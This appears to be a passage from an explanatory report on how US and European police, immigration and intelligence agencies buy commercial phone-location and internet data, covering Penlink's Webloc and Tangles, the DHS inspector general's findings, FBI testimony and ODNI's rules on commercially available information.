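| Texas Department of Public Safety | 2021–22 | $198,000 contract, part of a border programme |
| Los Angeles police | 2022–23 | 136 queries in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, both tools together |
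| Dallas police | 2025 | Described by the police as "not widely used" |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | 2022–23 | About $90,000; one analyst had used it "a few times" |

Other customers include police in Baltimore County, Durham and Elk Grove, the district attorneys of Queens and the Bronx, and West Virginia's homeland security department. The Pinal County sheriff's spokesperson said the office had not obtained a warrant. Meineck (2026) reports in *Gefährliches Überwachungs-Werkzeug breitet sich aus* that someone apparently also offered Webloc to a company, the luxury goods group LVMH.

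Police in Tucson, Arizona, gave the fullest account of how they used the tools. The department bought them in 2023 with money from a state border security fund, for investigations into sex trafficking. It then used them to investigate burglaries, robberies and the theft of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. In one case, police searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries. The phones' locations led them to an apartment where the phones had gone after each crime, to the bar where the suspect worked, and to his former girlfriend.

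Tucson's police also monitored protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Citizen Lab's account does not make clear whether they searched phone locations at the protests or only read posts about them. If they used Webloc to search phone locations, this would be a documented case of police using bought data to monitor people at a political event.

### The 96 information requests

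To find customers in Europe, Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in 14 countries and to six European Union bodies. None of them confirmed using Webloc.

Of 44 British police forces asked about Webloc, five said they held no information and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. One of the 39, Gwent Police, had first said it held relevant information. Police in Poland and four Danish government departments said they had not bought Webloc. The Dutch defence ministry, the Swedish police and the Romanian immigration inspectorate refused to answer, and authorities in Greece, Belgium, Italy, France and Bulgaria did not reply. Europol, the EU's police agency, admitted it had documents about Tangles and Webloc but would not release them. Having documents does not show that Europol bought either tool, and one of its data protection officials has described blocking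 a purchase from an Israeli intelligence provider he did not name.

Britain's Home Office said that it did not have tools from five competing vendors, but it would neither confirm nor deny having Webloc. Citizen Lab takes this difference as a sign that the Home Office has had access to Webloc. The inference is fair, though not proof, because the Home Office did not give the same answer about every product, which would have revealed nothing. The refusals from 39 police forces are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A central unit had sent forces a standard reply, so their answers may reflect that unit's decision rather than each force's own.

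Later reporting supports the suspicion about Britain. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) announced that Bloomberg had identified more customers. The Chinese-language summary *Penlink 的廣告定位監控系統 Webloc 與各國客戶* (2026) lists them as being in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. This summary and its English version, *Webloc, Penlink's ad-based location surveillance system, and its customers in more countries* (2026), also report that Austria's interior ministry, which had refused to answer Citizen Lab's request, is now a confirmed customer.

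### Penlink's reply

Citizen Lab sent Penlink a summary of its findings before publication. Penlink replied that the findings seemed to rest on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding, and that they included practices it had not engaged in since acquiring Cobwebs. It also said they covered products that no longer existed and countries where it did no business, but it did not name the products or countries. It did not deny selling to Hungary. It said its customers used its tools to find kidnapped children, fight trafficking and identify terrorist threats.

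Penlink's most specific claim was that Webloc contains only locations and device identifiers, not ages, genders, interests or websites visited. Penlink promised "demographic insights" in a 2025 document, which seems inconsistent with this claim, although software can also estimate demographic traits from locations. Even if the claim is true, locations alone can be enough to re-identify people.

The company also said that its suppliers get users' consent through SDKs and remove data for sensitive places such as hospitals, schools and religious institutions. Citizen Lab could not verify either claim. Removing data for religious buildings would make it harder to infer someone's faith from visits to a church or mosque, but it would not protect people marching down an ordinary street unless the suppliers also removed the data for that street on that day.

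Penlink said it complies with US state privacy laws but did not discuss European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. Citizen Lab considers it unlikely that someone who agrees to share their location with an app has validly consented to government surveillance.

### The dossiers on Portland protesters

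The best-documented use of either tool against protesters involved Tangles. In 2020, the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security signed a five-year Tangles contract worth up to $3 million. According to an internal DHS review, the office used the software that year to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon. Staff called the dossiers "baseball cards", though they were formally named Operational Background Reports.

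PBS, citing the review, reported that DHS's top leaders wanted a dossier on everyone taking part in the protests. Brian Murphy, who was running the intelligence office, advised that his staff could look only at people who had been arrested. Using arrests as the basis for dossiers narrowed the group considerably, but an arrest does not show that someone was violent, let alone part of an organised threat.

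Murphy also insisted on calling the violent protesters "Violent Antifa Anarchists Inspired". The review found that the office lacked overwhelming intelligence about their motives or affiliations. The political label came from an official, not a software prediction. A tool that gathers a person's posts and lists their friends can make such a label look well founded, because an analyst who expects to find anarchists will probably find something that fits.

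DHS released a heavily redacted version of the review in 2021 and an almost complete one in October 2022, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. Levinson (2022) writes in *Newly un-redacted report shows how feds politicized response to 2020 Portland protests* that the newly unredacted passages show that Chad Wolf and Ken Cuccinelli, then the department's acting secretary and acting deputy secretary, led efforts to politicise intelligence work in Portland.

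None of these accounts indicates that bought location data went into the dossiers. Tangles focuses on public information, and a 2021 DHS licensing document concerns Tangles and Lynx but does not mention Webloc. On the available evidence, the dossiers were based on public posts, although Citizen Lab could not establish whether Tangles itself includes data from brokers.

The government already had the names of the people under arrest, so it needed Tangles only to find out more about them. To compile a dossier on everyone in the crowd, as the leaders originally wanted, it would first have needed to know who was there. Bought data could have made more difference here, because Webloc could have supplied a list of phones and, for many of them, a home address.

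### Evidence of use against other dissenters

Cobwebs presented protesters as people its customers might want to monitor. A leaked Tangles training manual from 2020 used Black Lives Matter groups, protesters and a journalist as example targets. Another from 2022 explained how to target people who had protested on 6 January 2021. The examples changed with the government in Washington, which suggests the company adapted its sales material to whoever was in power. The manuals show what Cobwebs thought its customers wanted, but they don't show how customers used Tangles.

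Meta, which owns Facebook, has more direct evidence. In 2021, it banned Cobwebs from its platforms and reported that Cobwebs's customers had frequently targeted activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico. Cobwebs called the report false. Meta could see fake accounts trying to trick people into revealing information, but it could not have seen searches in Webloc.

Nobody outside an agency can normally see such a search. The person whose phone it finds isn't notified, and the maker of the app that supplied the location doesn't know about it either. A contract shows that an agency could search for protesters' phones, but proving that it did would take something like a query log, an internal report or a witness. Among the known customers, Tucson's internal report is the closest to such evidence, and it became public only because the police had asked the state to reimburse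 them and someone requested the paperwork.

The *Texas Observer* contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers in Texas, where nearly 20 sheriff's offices have had a Tangles login. None could point to a case in which court records mentioned the software. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that the tools were either a massive waste of money or something the police were hiding from judges and defendants. The omission could also be less deliberate, if officers treat the software's results as a tip and then gather other evidence to present in court.

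## US border, immigration and police agencies as buyers

Court cases have revealed very little about how US federal agencies use purchased location data, so most public knowledge of it comes from contracts, internal reviews, one critical audit and officials' answers to Congress.

The immigration agencies were already buying commercial data regularly when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on them in February 2020. According to FedScoop's *ICE says it's stopped using commercial telemetry data*, ICE had nine contracts for two location databases and ran more than 16,000 searches, about 22 a day, over fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The digital rights group EFF reports that ICE, CBP and the FBI bought data from Venntel and used it to identify immigrants who later faced arrest.

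### The advertising-ID pilot

CBP ran its pilot with advertising IDs from 2019 to 2021. According to Gizmodo, the stated goal was to support the agency's "targeting, vetting, analysis" and related work. In border enforcement, "targeting" usually means choosing which travellers and cargo to check more closely.

In its privacy analysis for the pilot, CBP (2022) wrote that the data came from advertising auctions and from SDKs in tens of thousands of apps. The data covered phones only while they were in use. Analysts could look up where a phone had been but could not follow it live. CBP planned to keep the pilot's data until it set a retention period, so in effect there was no limit.

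Much of the analysis describes planned activity, and redactions hide who could request searches. It is therefore good evidence of what CBP bought but gives little information about whom the agency tracked.

The DHS Privacy Office reviewed the plan and told CBP that it needed a new privacy impact assessment, a fuller document that agencies are supposed to publish. The office also wanted CBP to explain how advertising IDs "become linked to an individual" during analysis. CBP did not issue an assessment until August 2024, about three years after the pilot ended.

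### The inspector general's 2023 report

In September 2023, the DHS inspector general reported that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken DHS privacy policies and the E-Government Act of 2002 when they bought phone location data. The law requires an agency to have an approved privacy impact assessment before it buys or develops technology that handles personal information, and none of the three had one for this data.

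In their March 2026 letter, Wyden and colleagues summarise the report as finding that the agencies broke federal law "through their warrantless purchase and use of location data". This wording is easy to misread, because the agencies broke the law by lacking the assessments, not by lacking warrants. The report therefore does not settle whether buying the data requires a judge's approval. The assessments mattered because the public would have learned of the purchases from them.

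The agencies also had weak controls on their own staff. According to the letter, employees shared accounts and passwords, and supervisors never reviewed the logs for signs of abuse. One DHS employee used the data to track coworkers. When employees share an account, even a complete log can't show which of them ran a search.

ICE officials had argued that the data was "anonymized" and so was not personally identifiable information. This was a weak defence, since ICE was buying the data to investigate people. In a sales pitch to ICE quoted by the ACLU, Gravy Analytics told customers, "What you do and where you do it defines who you are".

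### Whether the agencies stopped

The inspector general recommended that CBP and ICE stop using the data until they obtained approved assessments. ICE refused at first, but in January 2024 it told FedScoop that it had stopped. CBP said it had ended its contract after fiscal year 2023. The Secret Service would not discuss its methods.

Later that year, ICE said that it had received no new requests to use the data since December 2022 and that none of its operational units had received approval to buy it since 2021. Yet ICE had insisted in 2023 on continuing to use the data and was now seeking approval for a new privacy assessment, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. It would have had little need for an assessment if it had given up the data for good. Soon after the inspector general's report, the researcher Jack Poulson claimed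 that ICE had been getting around its own "commercial data pause" through an irregular contract. This is one researcher's reading of contract records, and the inspector general's report did not mention it.

In its August 2024 assessment, CBP said its platforms received data only from providers that had verified people's consent to the sale of their location data. Wyden and colleagues call this false, citing an order the FTC finalised in January 2025 against Venntel, one of CBP's suppliers, over location data collected without consent. The order settled the FTC's allegations without a trial, but it makes CBP's assurance hard to believe.

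DHS also promised a department-wide policy on such data by June 2024. The recommendation to write one was still open on 9 September 2026, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026).

### ICE's contracts in 2025 and 2026

ICE resumed buying location data in September 2025, about 20 months after it said it had stopped. It signed a $2.3 million contract with Penlink that included Webloc, according to The Daily Perspective's *US Lawmakers Push for Probe Into ICE's Warrantless Location Tracking* (2026). ICE awarded the contract without competition.

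ICE's interest extended beyond Webloc. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* (March 2026) reported that ICE had recently expressed interest in "Ad Tech" data for its investigations. ICE did so in procurement documents, which do not show that it bought any.

Location searches make up only a small part of ICE's surveillance spending. The table combines the Penlink contract with larger deals and plans described in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) and *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026).

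| Supplier | Date | Amount | What ICE pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACI | September 2020 to March 2025 | About $106 million | Continuous monitoring of up to 1 million people |
| Penlink | September 2025 | $2.3 million | Webloc and Tangles |
| Thomson Reuters | Awarded September 2026 | $125 million | Continuous monitoring of 1 million people |
| No supplier named | Planned, September 2026 | Over $100 million | 142 intelligence analysts |
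| Penlink | Planned, October 2026 | Not given | An AI assistant for searching communication records |

CACI, a defence technology company, supplied alerts and real-time data from sources that included the "deep web" (pages that ordinary search engines don't index). If ICE used the system's full capacity, it paid about $24 per person per year. No agency could pay staff to watch a million people at that price, though an automatic alert is far less thorough than a human investigator.

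Thomson Reuters is taking over this work for ICE, which wants the new service to identify "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior" before a crime happens. In 2025, ICE asked companies about data sources including court and property records, social media posts, international travel and geolocation. It later changed the requirements, so the final service may not include phone locations.

It is doubtful that ICE can predict who will commit crimes. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Wilkinson that researchers have found no consistent way to predict who will become a criminal. Base rates are also a problem, as in the city-wide search for protest organisers. If few of the million people are planning a crime, even a fairly accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. ICE may choose people it already has reason to suspect, which would raise the share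 of correct flags, but its selection rules are not public.

The planned Penlink platform is the clearest case of ICE seeking a language model to analyse communication and location records. Agents would ask an assistant in plain English to summarise, map or chart the data, and it would translate and transcribe recordings. The platform would hold billions of records, including live wiretaps, phone locations, emails, browsing histories and bank data, and at least 500 agents could use it at once. Much of this data normally comes from legal demands. ICE's notice does not mention adding Webloc's data.

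If ICE did connect the two, an agent could ask one system about a person's calls and movements without knowing which records ICE had obtained by court order and which it had bought. The requirements include logging every use of the assistant, but the logs would help an audit only if someone read them, and supervisors had failed to read the logs for the earlier location databases.

The 142 analysts may matter as much as the software, because they could follow up many leads that ICE now has no time for. They would work in 24 field offices and three national centres.

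### The leaked list of tools

In July 2026, 404 Media published a leaked list of surveillance and investigative tools available across ICE. According to Cushing (2026) on the technology site Techdirt, the list includes smartphone location data, Clearview AI's face recognition, a national database of number-plate scans, the insurance claims database ISO ClaimSearch, and consumer complaints made to the FTC. The FTC complaints already belong to the government, so a ban on buying data would not affect them.

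The list apparently dates from 2024, the year ICE said it had stopped using purchased phone location data. The two seem to conflict, though an old entry could have stayed on the internal list after a contract ended. The list shows what data ICE officers could access, but not how often anyone used it.

### Calls for an investigation

On 3 March 2026, 72 members of Congress asked the inspector general for a second investigation of location data purchases. They asked about searches for protesters. They also asked whether DHS agencies were buying illegally obtained data, whether the agencies audited employees' searches, and why the department still had no policy. ICE had arranged a 10 February briefing for Senator Wyden's staff on the Penlink contract but cancelled it the day before without explanation.

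As of 9 September 2026, no public record showed that the inspector general had opened the investigation they requested. A broader audit had begun in February, before their letter. According to *Following Warner, Kaine Pressure, DHS Inspector General Launches Audit of DHS Data* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), it examines how DHS agencies, including ICE, collect, store, use and share sensitive personal information. That could include purchased location data, but the audit is not specifically about it.

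The inspector general has had trouble doing this work. On 2 March, he told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office and cut off its access to several databases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). DHS's general counsel rejected the complaint, calling it close to misrepresentation. In April, a partial government shutdown led the office to pause about 85% of its audits and reviews, including those of no-bid contracts. The office announced new reviews of immigration detention in June, so at least some work had probably resumed.

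Cato scholar Eddington writes in *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* (2026) that ICE and CBP have used bought data against citizens who protest against federal agents. He cites reporting by the US broadcaster NPR that ICE used a "broad web of surveillance tools" to monitor and intimidate critics. This is evidence that ICE watches its critics, but it doesn't show that ICE uses bought data to do so, because the tools could be face recognition and government files. An auditor with the search logs could check whether they included bought location data.

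### What the FBI's directors told Congress

In 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray testified that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. He acknowledged that it had bought such data in the past.

Wray's statement did not rule out buying other kinds of personal data, or location data from other sources. In 2022, the FBI contracted for thousands of licences for Babel Street's social media and open-source platform, according to Criminal Legal News. The contract does not contradict his statement, because Babel Street sells its phone location tool, Locate X, separately.

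On 18 March 2026, Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether Wray's statement was still true and asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Mackey reports in *Kash Patel Admits Under Oath FBI Is Buying Location Data on Americans* that Patel answered under oath, "We do purchase commercially available information". According to Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Patel added that the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and had led to "some valuable intelligence".

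The Washington Times (2026) took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data collected through online advertisements. Patel's quoted words were less specific. He was answering a question about location data and made no exception for it, so his answer most naturally means that the FBI buys some. But he did not name a supplier, say whether the data came from advertising or describe how agents use it. Since 2023, the FBI has stopped denying that it currently buys advertising location data, and its director has declined to rule out buying Americans' locations.

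The FBI can also open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that needs no warrant, before it has evidence of a crime. Agents may search commercial databases as part of an assessment. Eddington describes a restricted government audit, dated January 2026, which found that the bureau had carried out assessments of more than 1,000 news outlets, politicians and religious organisations. He does not show that agents searched phone locations in any of these cases.

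### Local police and Fog Data Science

Police departments can buy similar data without going through a federal agency. Fog Data Science has sold raw location data about individuals to federal, state and local law enforcement, Cyphers (2022) reported for EFF in *Inside Fog Data Science, the Secretive Company Selling Mass Surveillance to Local Police*. The data comes from thousands of Android and iPhone apps, not from phone masts or technology companies such as Google. Because it covers individuals rather than area totals, police can use it for the same kind of tracking that federal agencies do.

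Federal oversight mostly does not cover purchases by local police. The E-Government Act applies to federal agencies, so it does not require a privacy assessment from a city police department that buys from Fog. The DHS inspector general cannot audit a sheriff's search logs in the way his office audited CBP's. Some states and cities have their own rules. Elsewhere, residents may learn of a purchase only if someone requests the contract or an officer mentions it.

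### The case for buying

Police most need bought data when they have no suspect. A legal demand for phone records often starts with a known person or number, while a buyer can start with a place and see which phones were there. A Texas sheriff's office did this when it searched for phones that had been at both a shop and an immigration checkpoint. When ICE refused to stop using bought data in 2023, DHS argued that the data could "fill knowledge gaps and produce investigative leads".

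Buying data is also faster, because an officer with a licence can search at once instead of writing an application and waiting for a judge and then a phone company. The delay could matter in a kidnapping or missing-person case, although US law already lets phone companies voluntarily disclose a customer's location in a life-threatening emergency. Phone companies can also often find a phone's current location, while CBP's pilot offered only past locations. Webloc's hourly updates have narrowed that gap, at least for phones that appear in its data.

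Senator Tom Cotton, who defended the FBI's purchases, compared them to searching rubbish that people have left on the kerb, in which "you no longer have a privacy interest". The comparison is weak because people know when they put out their rubbish but usually don't know that an app is passing on their location. A better version of his argument is that police should not be less informed than a marketing company. Eddington responded in an interview with FedScoop that a car rental company can't send armed agents to break down someone's door.

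Evidence of results is thin. Patel gave no example of the valuable intelligence. Thomson Reuters told The Verge in 2022 that its work with ICE had helped save more than 20 trafficking victims during the Miami Super Bowl. But the company was describing its own product, and it is unclear from the claim what part the data played. The claim also covers the company's wider work for ICE, not phone locations in particular. Tucson's theft investigation is more convincing because the police described how phone locations led them to an apartment and a suspect, though one successful case doesn't show how often such searches fail.

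CBP may offer the most useful evidence on whether agencies need purchased location data. It began evaluating phone location data in 2018 and told FedScoop that it had no need for the data after its contracts expired in 2023. This suggests the data was not essential to its work, although CBP was also under pressure from the inspector general and had a reason to play down the loss.

ICE could provide much better evidence than anecdotes. It ran more than 16,000 searches in two years, but the public has no figures for how many led to an arrest, found a missing person or produced nothing. It is also unclear how many of the successes investigators could have achieved with a warrant. Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the US intelligence agencies published their first statistics on buying commercial data in September 2026, and argues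 that federal law enforcement should do the same. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, DHS said it would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". The need to protect those methods may justify withholding how a search works, but a yearly count of searches and results would reveal very little about them.

Good results in trafficking or kidnapping cases would justify buying the data only for those cases. Tucson's police bought Webloc for trafficking investigations but soon used it for more than that.

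## US military and intelligence agencies as buyers

Military and intelligence agencies buy many of the same records that police and immigration agencies buy, mainly to learn about people and threats abroad. They also get Americans' records, because vendors often sell worldwide files and much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States. The public knows about these purchases mostly from journalists, letters to Congress and a partly declassified report.

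### Four known purchases

In 2020, the technology site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command, which oversees units such as the Navy SEALs, had bought access to location data from ordinary apps. According to Just Security, one was a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and others had millions of users in the United States. The command said it used the data to support missions overseas. There is no public evidence that it used the data to track any American.

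The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, has disclosed that it paid another agency to buy phone location data. It kept US locations in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the DIA's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. Staff received approval five times in the two and a half years to January 2021. These details appear in ODNI (2022), a report on purchased data by advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies.

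The DIA's five approvals can't be compared directly with the 16,000 searches that ICE ran in two years, because one approval could cover a single phone or every phone in a city. The DIA told Congress only that the five were for "authorized purposes".

The National Security Agency (NSA) buys records of internet traffic called "netflow" data, including records of communications entirely within the United States. It confirmed this in a letter to Senator Wyden dated 11 December 2023, which he published the next month. A netflow record shows which two internet addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. This can still be revealing if one address is someone's home connection and the other belongs to a clinic or a campaign group.

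The NSA also denied buying location data from phones "known to be used" in the United States. The word "known" weakens this assurance. The DIA's supplier didn't sort phones by country, and a buyer of such unsorted data may find out which phones are used in the United States only after delivery.

Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, the database includes some people's browsing histories and the contents of communications, so it can reveal more than netflow data. In 2022, Senator Ron Wyden said a whistleblower had complained that the Naval Criminal Investigative Service was buying and using netflow data without a warrant. The allegation concerns one service and does not show whose records its investigators looked at.

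### What the advisory panel found

At Avril Haines's confirmation hearing to become Director of National Intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden asked her to review intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data, according to his office. The panel she appointed finished its report in January 2022. Her office (ODNI) released a redacted version in June 2023, after pressure from Wyden and a records request from the privacy group EPIC, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023).

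The panel concluded that the agencies bought a large amount of data, but it could not say how much because the agencies did not know. A request in early 2021 had not produced complete or reliable answers. The panel therefore asked only for samples and warned that its report was far from a full survey.

An agency can acquire purchased data without signing a contract for it. A police force, a foreign government or another part of the military may pass the data on. A contractor may also use the data to provide a service, and the contract for that service may not mention data. The panel recommended that agencies also check what data enters their computer systems and what analysts cite in their reports.

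In discussing the data's sensitivity, the panel wrote that an agency could use it to "identify every person who attended a protest or rally". It did not report that any agency had done so. It also warned of blackmail and stalking, noting that officials had already used other intelligence data to spy on romantic partners.

ODNI's panel criticized the agencies' own rules, which count anything the public can buy as "publicly available", the same category as a newspaper. CIA staff must use the least intrusive technique that will work, and the agency's rules generally treat collecting public information as one of the least intrusive. An agency may therefore have a reason to buy a file on millions of people even when it could demand only one person's records. The panel thought the purchase would sometimes invade privacy more than the demand.

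The panel looked only at data that private customers could also buy. This is a significant gap because some vendors, such as Venntel, sell only to the public sector. The panel acknowledged that its work would probably need extending if agencies turned out to buy much data from such vendors.

The panel had no doubt that purchased data was valuable. It urged the agencies to publish examples, and they supplied two. In one, the NSA used commercial data to find 49 more internet addresses linked to Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that hackers often misuse. The other involved studying how disasters and disease affect population movements. Neither example shows why an agency would need data on the movements of identifiable Americans.

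A better argument for location data is that it could help agencies obey the law. The NSA may use one of its main surveillance powers only against foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, and phone locations could show that a target has entered the United States. The panel also listed training AI models as a possible use, but gave no example.

### How an agency decides that data is sensitive

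The panel asked for common standards and more precise rules on sensitive data. ODNI responded in May 2024 with its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. A memorandum later replaced the framework, and on 6 February 2025 ODNI signed what it called a technical amendment to the memorandum. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, the amended memorandum requires annual reports to Congress and a public report every two years.

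Just Security describes two tests for whether a dataset is sensitive:

- It contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information.
- It contains more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of Americans' activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

If either test is met, the agency should consider safeguards such as restricting access to the data, requiring written justification and approval for its use, and deleting information about Americans.

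The agency itself decides whether a dataset meets a test and which safeguards to apply. Just Security criticises this discretion and also objects that the framework doesn't name location data as a sensitive category. The panel had wanted some flexibility because agencies have different missions. But it had also found the older sensitivity rules too general, since they left agencies considerable discretion over when and how to apply them. The framework seems to have left much of that discretion in place.

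Some military branches took a long time to write their own rules. The Air Force had rules by September 2024 and reissued them in August 2025. The Space Force issued its first rules, *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), in May 2026, two years after the original framework. ODNI still lists the framework on its website, with a notice that intelligence policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

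### Phone locations in one city

Suppose an agency wants to buy three months of location data for 300,000 phones in an American city, listed by advertising ID instead of name. Under the first test, the agency could argue that the data contains no personally identifiable information, as ICE officials did about their own data. That argument would be weak because such phones are often easy to link to their owners. The panel had asked how much removing names reduces the sensitivity of data if an agency can easily re-identify the people in it.

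The file would meet the second test anyway, because three months of data covering nights and working days is enough to establish the routines of many thousands of people. An agency that applied the framework in good faith would therefore have to treat the file as sensitive. The table compares it with two other invented files.

| File | Does it show Americans' pattern of life? | What is left if the agency deletes Americans' records? |
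|---|---|---|
| 300,000 phones in a US city for three months | Yes, for many thousands of people | Almost nothing |
| 5,000 phones at a protest in that city for one afternoon | Probably not, because it shows no routine | Almost nothing |
| 300,000 phones in a foreign city for three months, 1,000 of them Americans' | Yes, but the agency decides whether 1,000 people is a trivial number | 299,000 phones |

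The protest file is the most worrying of the three for dissenters, but it fits the pattern-of-life test least well. The agency could still treat the file as sensitive because it shows who took part in a political event, or because the agency can link the phones to names, but this would again depend on the agency's own judgement.

Deleting Americans' records is a sensible safeguard for the foreign file. It would defeat the purpose of buying either American file, so an agency that still wanted the data would probably choose other safeguards. It could restrict access to the file and require approval for each search, much as the DIA did. Requiring approval from senior officials can keep searches rare, but those officials work for the agency that wants the information, and no judge has to approve the search.

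Just Security also warns that language models may make many of the safeguards less effective, and that the framework doesn't address this. For example, restricting access to a few analysts no longer limits the work to what they can do by hand.

### The first public report

ODNI published its first public report on commercial data in September 2026. According to Sherman, the report was short. It summarised the framework, gave new statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, and disclosed some of what they use it for and spend on it. This is progress since 2021, when ODNI could not get reliable answers from the agencies even for internal purposes.

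Any count of sensitive data depends on what the agencies classify as sensitive. If an agency decided that the 300,000 phones were anonymous and their owners' routines didn't matter, the count would leave out that file. The number of datasets is also a poor measure of how many people are affected, since one dataset may cover a few thousand phones and another a hundred million.

Spending is not a much better measure. Location data can be cheap, as Datastream's price showed, so a small budget can buy data on many people. One agency can also pay for another's purchase, as the DIA did. The number of searches for Americans, and the reasons for them, would be more informative than either figure.

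The report covers only the intelligence agencies, so it leaves out most purchases by immigration agencies and police. Sherman argues that the report has widened the transparency gap between those buyers and the intelligence agencies.

### A shared portal and a breach

ODNI has also tried to make bought data easier to use. The Intercept (2025) reported in May on plans for a shared portal that would give intelligence agencies access to commercial data, including the most sensitive tier. ODNI wanted private companies to build and manage a "commercial data consortium", because agencies had more data than they could keep organised and were wasting money on uncoordinated purchases. ODNI mentioned types of data ranging from agricultural data to "sentiment analysis", which usually means using software to judge the opinions or emotions in people's writing.

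A portal could provide the catalogue that the panel recommended and make searches easier to audit. It could also let one agency search data that another bought for a different purpose. The panel called such reuse "mission creep" and warned that a dataset that carries little risk in one use may carry much more in another.

Putting data in one place also makes it a more attractive target for hackers. In November 2026, the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence, which comes from public and commercial sources. The *New York Times* first reported the breach, and Starks (2026) confirmed it in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. The hackers exposed some unclassified information, but a source told Starks that the exposure was limited and involved no classified information.

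It is unclear whether the hackers got any purchased data. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that systems of this type take in "paid data feeds" as well as news and satellite images. He was speaking generally, so his comment doesn't show that this system held location or browsing records. The CIA declined to comment.

Bernstein was more concerned about what hackers could learn from analysts' searches. If a system logs these searches, a hacker who stole the log could see which topics the CIA is following. The log of a system that holds phone locations could also reveal whom the agency is tracking, which might endanger those people more than the theft of a file covering millions.

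### The Army's files and the law since

Critics of these purchases often cite CONUS Intel, the Army programme that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans during the Vietnam War. Just Security uses it as an example of the military exploiting foreign intelligence for domestic political purposes. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance because the plaintiffs complained mainly that it discouraged free speech, without showing a more specific injury.

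The rules are stricter now. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, federal agencies generally may not keep records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. The law also requires agencies to notify the public about their systems of records. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they collect information on Americans. The CIA's procedures forbid collecting such information "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon's procedures allow staff to collect it intentionally only if they reasonably believe it is necessary for an authorised mission.

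An agency that openly copied CONUS Intel today would probably break these rules. But the same executive order requires the procedures to permit collecting publicly available information, which the agencies define to include much of what brokers sell. The word "solely" could also exempt an agency that has a second purpose, such as looking for foreign influence in a protest movement.

The Trump administration has made it easier to claim a foreign intelligence purpose. Just Security notes that it has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and some Palestinian non-profits as terrorist organisations. An American group with a loose connection to one of them could then become a subject of foreign intelligence. In 2025, the administration also sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests. These actions are reasons to worry about what the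 Pentagon might do, especially now that it has contracts for AI models on its classified networks. They do not show that the Pentagon has used purchased data against protesters.

The Privacy Act's limit on political records is also harder to apply to bulk purchases than to the Army's old methods. The Army had to choose a protester and open a file on them, and that file would be a clear record of their political activity. Location data bought for some other reason may already show who was at a march, but the agency could argue that it has no record of anyone's politics until an analyst searches for the phones that were there. Rules on who may run such a search, and why, are therefore at least as important as rules on what an agency may keep.

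## European intelligence services as buyers

European intelligence services buy personal data too, but the public knows less about their purchases than about American ones. Hungary, where at least three agencies have used Webloc, is the best-documented case. Elsewhere, much of the evidence comes from the committees and inspectors that oversee the services. The Berlin think tank Interface asked these overseers how much of the purchasing they can see and what they can do about it, and published the results in June 2026.

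### What the overseers can see

Interface received written answers to its questionnaire from ten delegations. In May 2025, it also held a workshop at the Council of Europe with people from twelve oversight bodies in nine European countries, Canada and the United States. The table shows some of the main results.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the oversight body hear of a new contract before the service signs it? | All but one said no |
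| Can it delay or block the contract? | None could |
| Must an independent body approve purchases in advance? | In two countries |
| Can it see logs of how the service processed the data? | Nine could, and one could request copies |
| Can it order the service to delete a bought dataset? | Two could |
| Has it audited transfers of bought data to other agencies? | None reported doing so |

Survey answers about advance approval can easily mislead. Half of the countries said in the questionnaire that at least some purchases needed prior authorisation, but Interface then realised that this could mean approval by a superior in the same agency. When it asked at the workshop about approval by a body outside the executive, only two countries said they had it.

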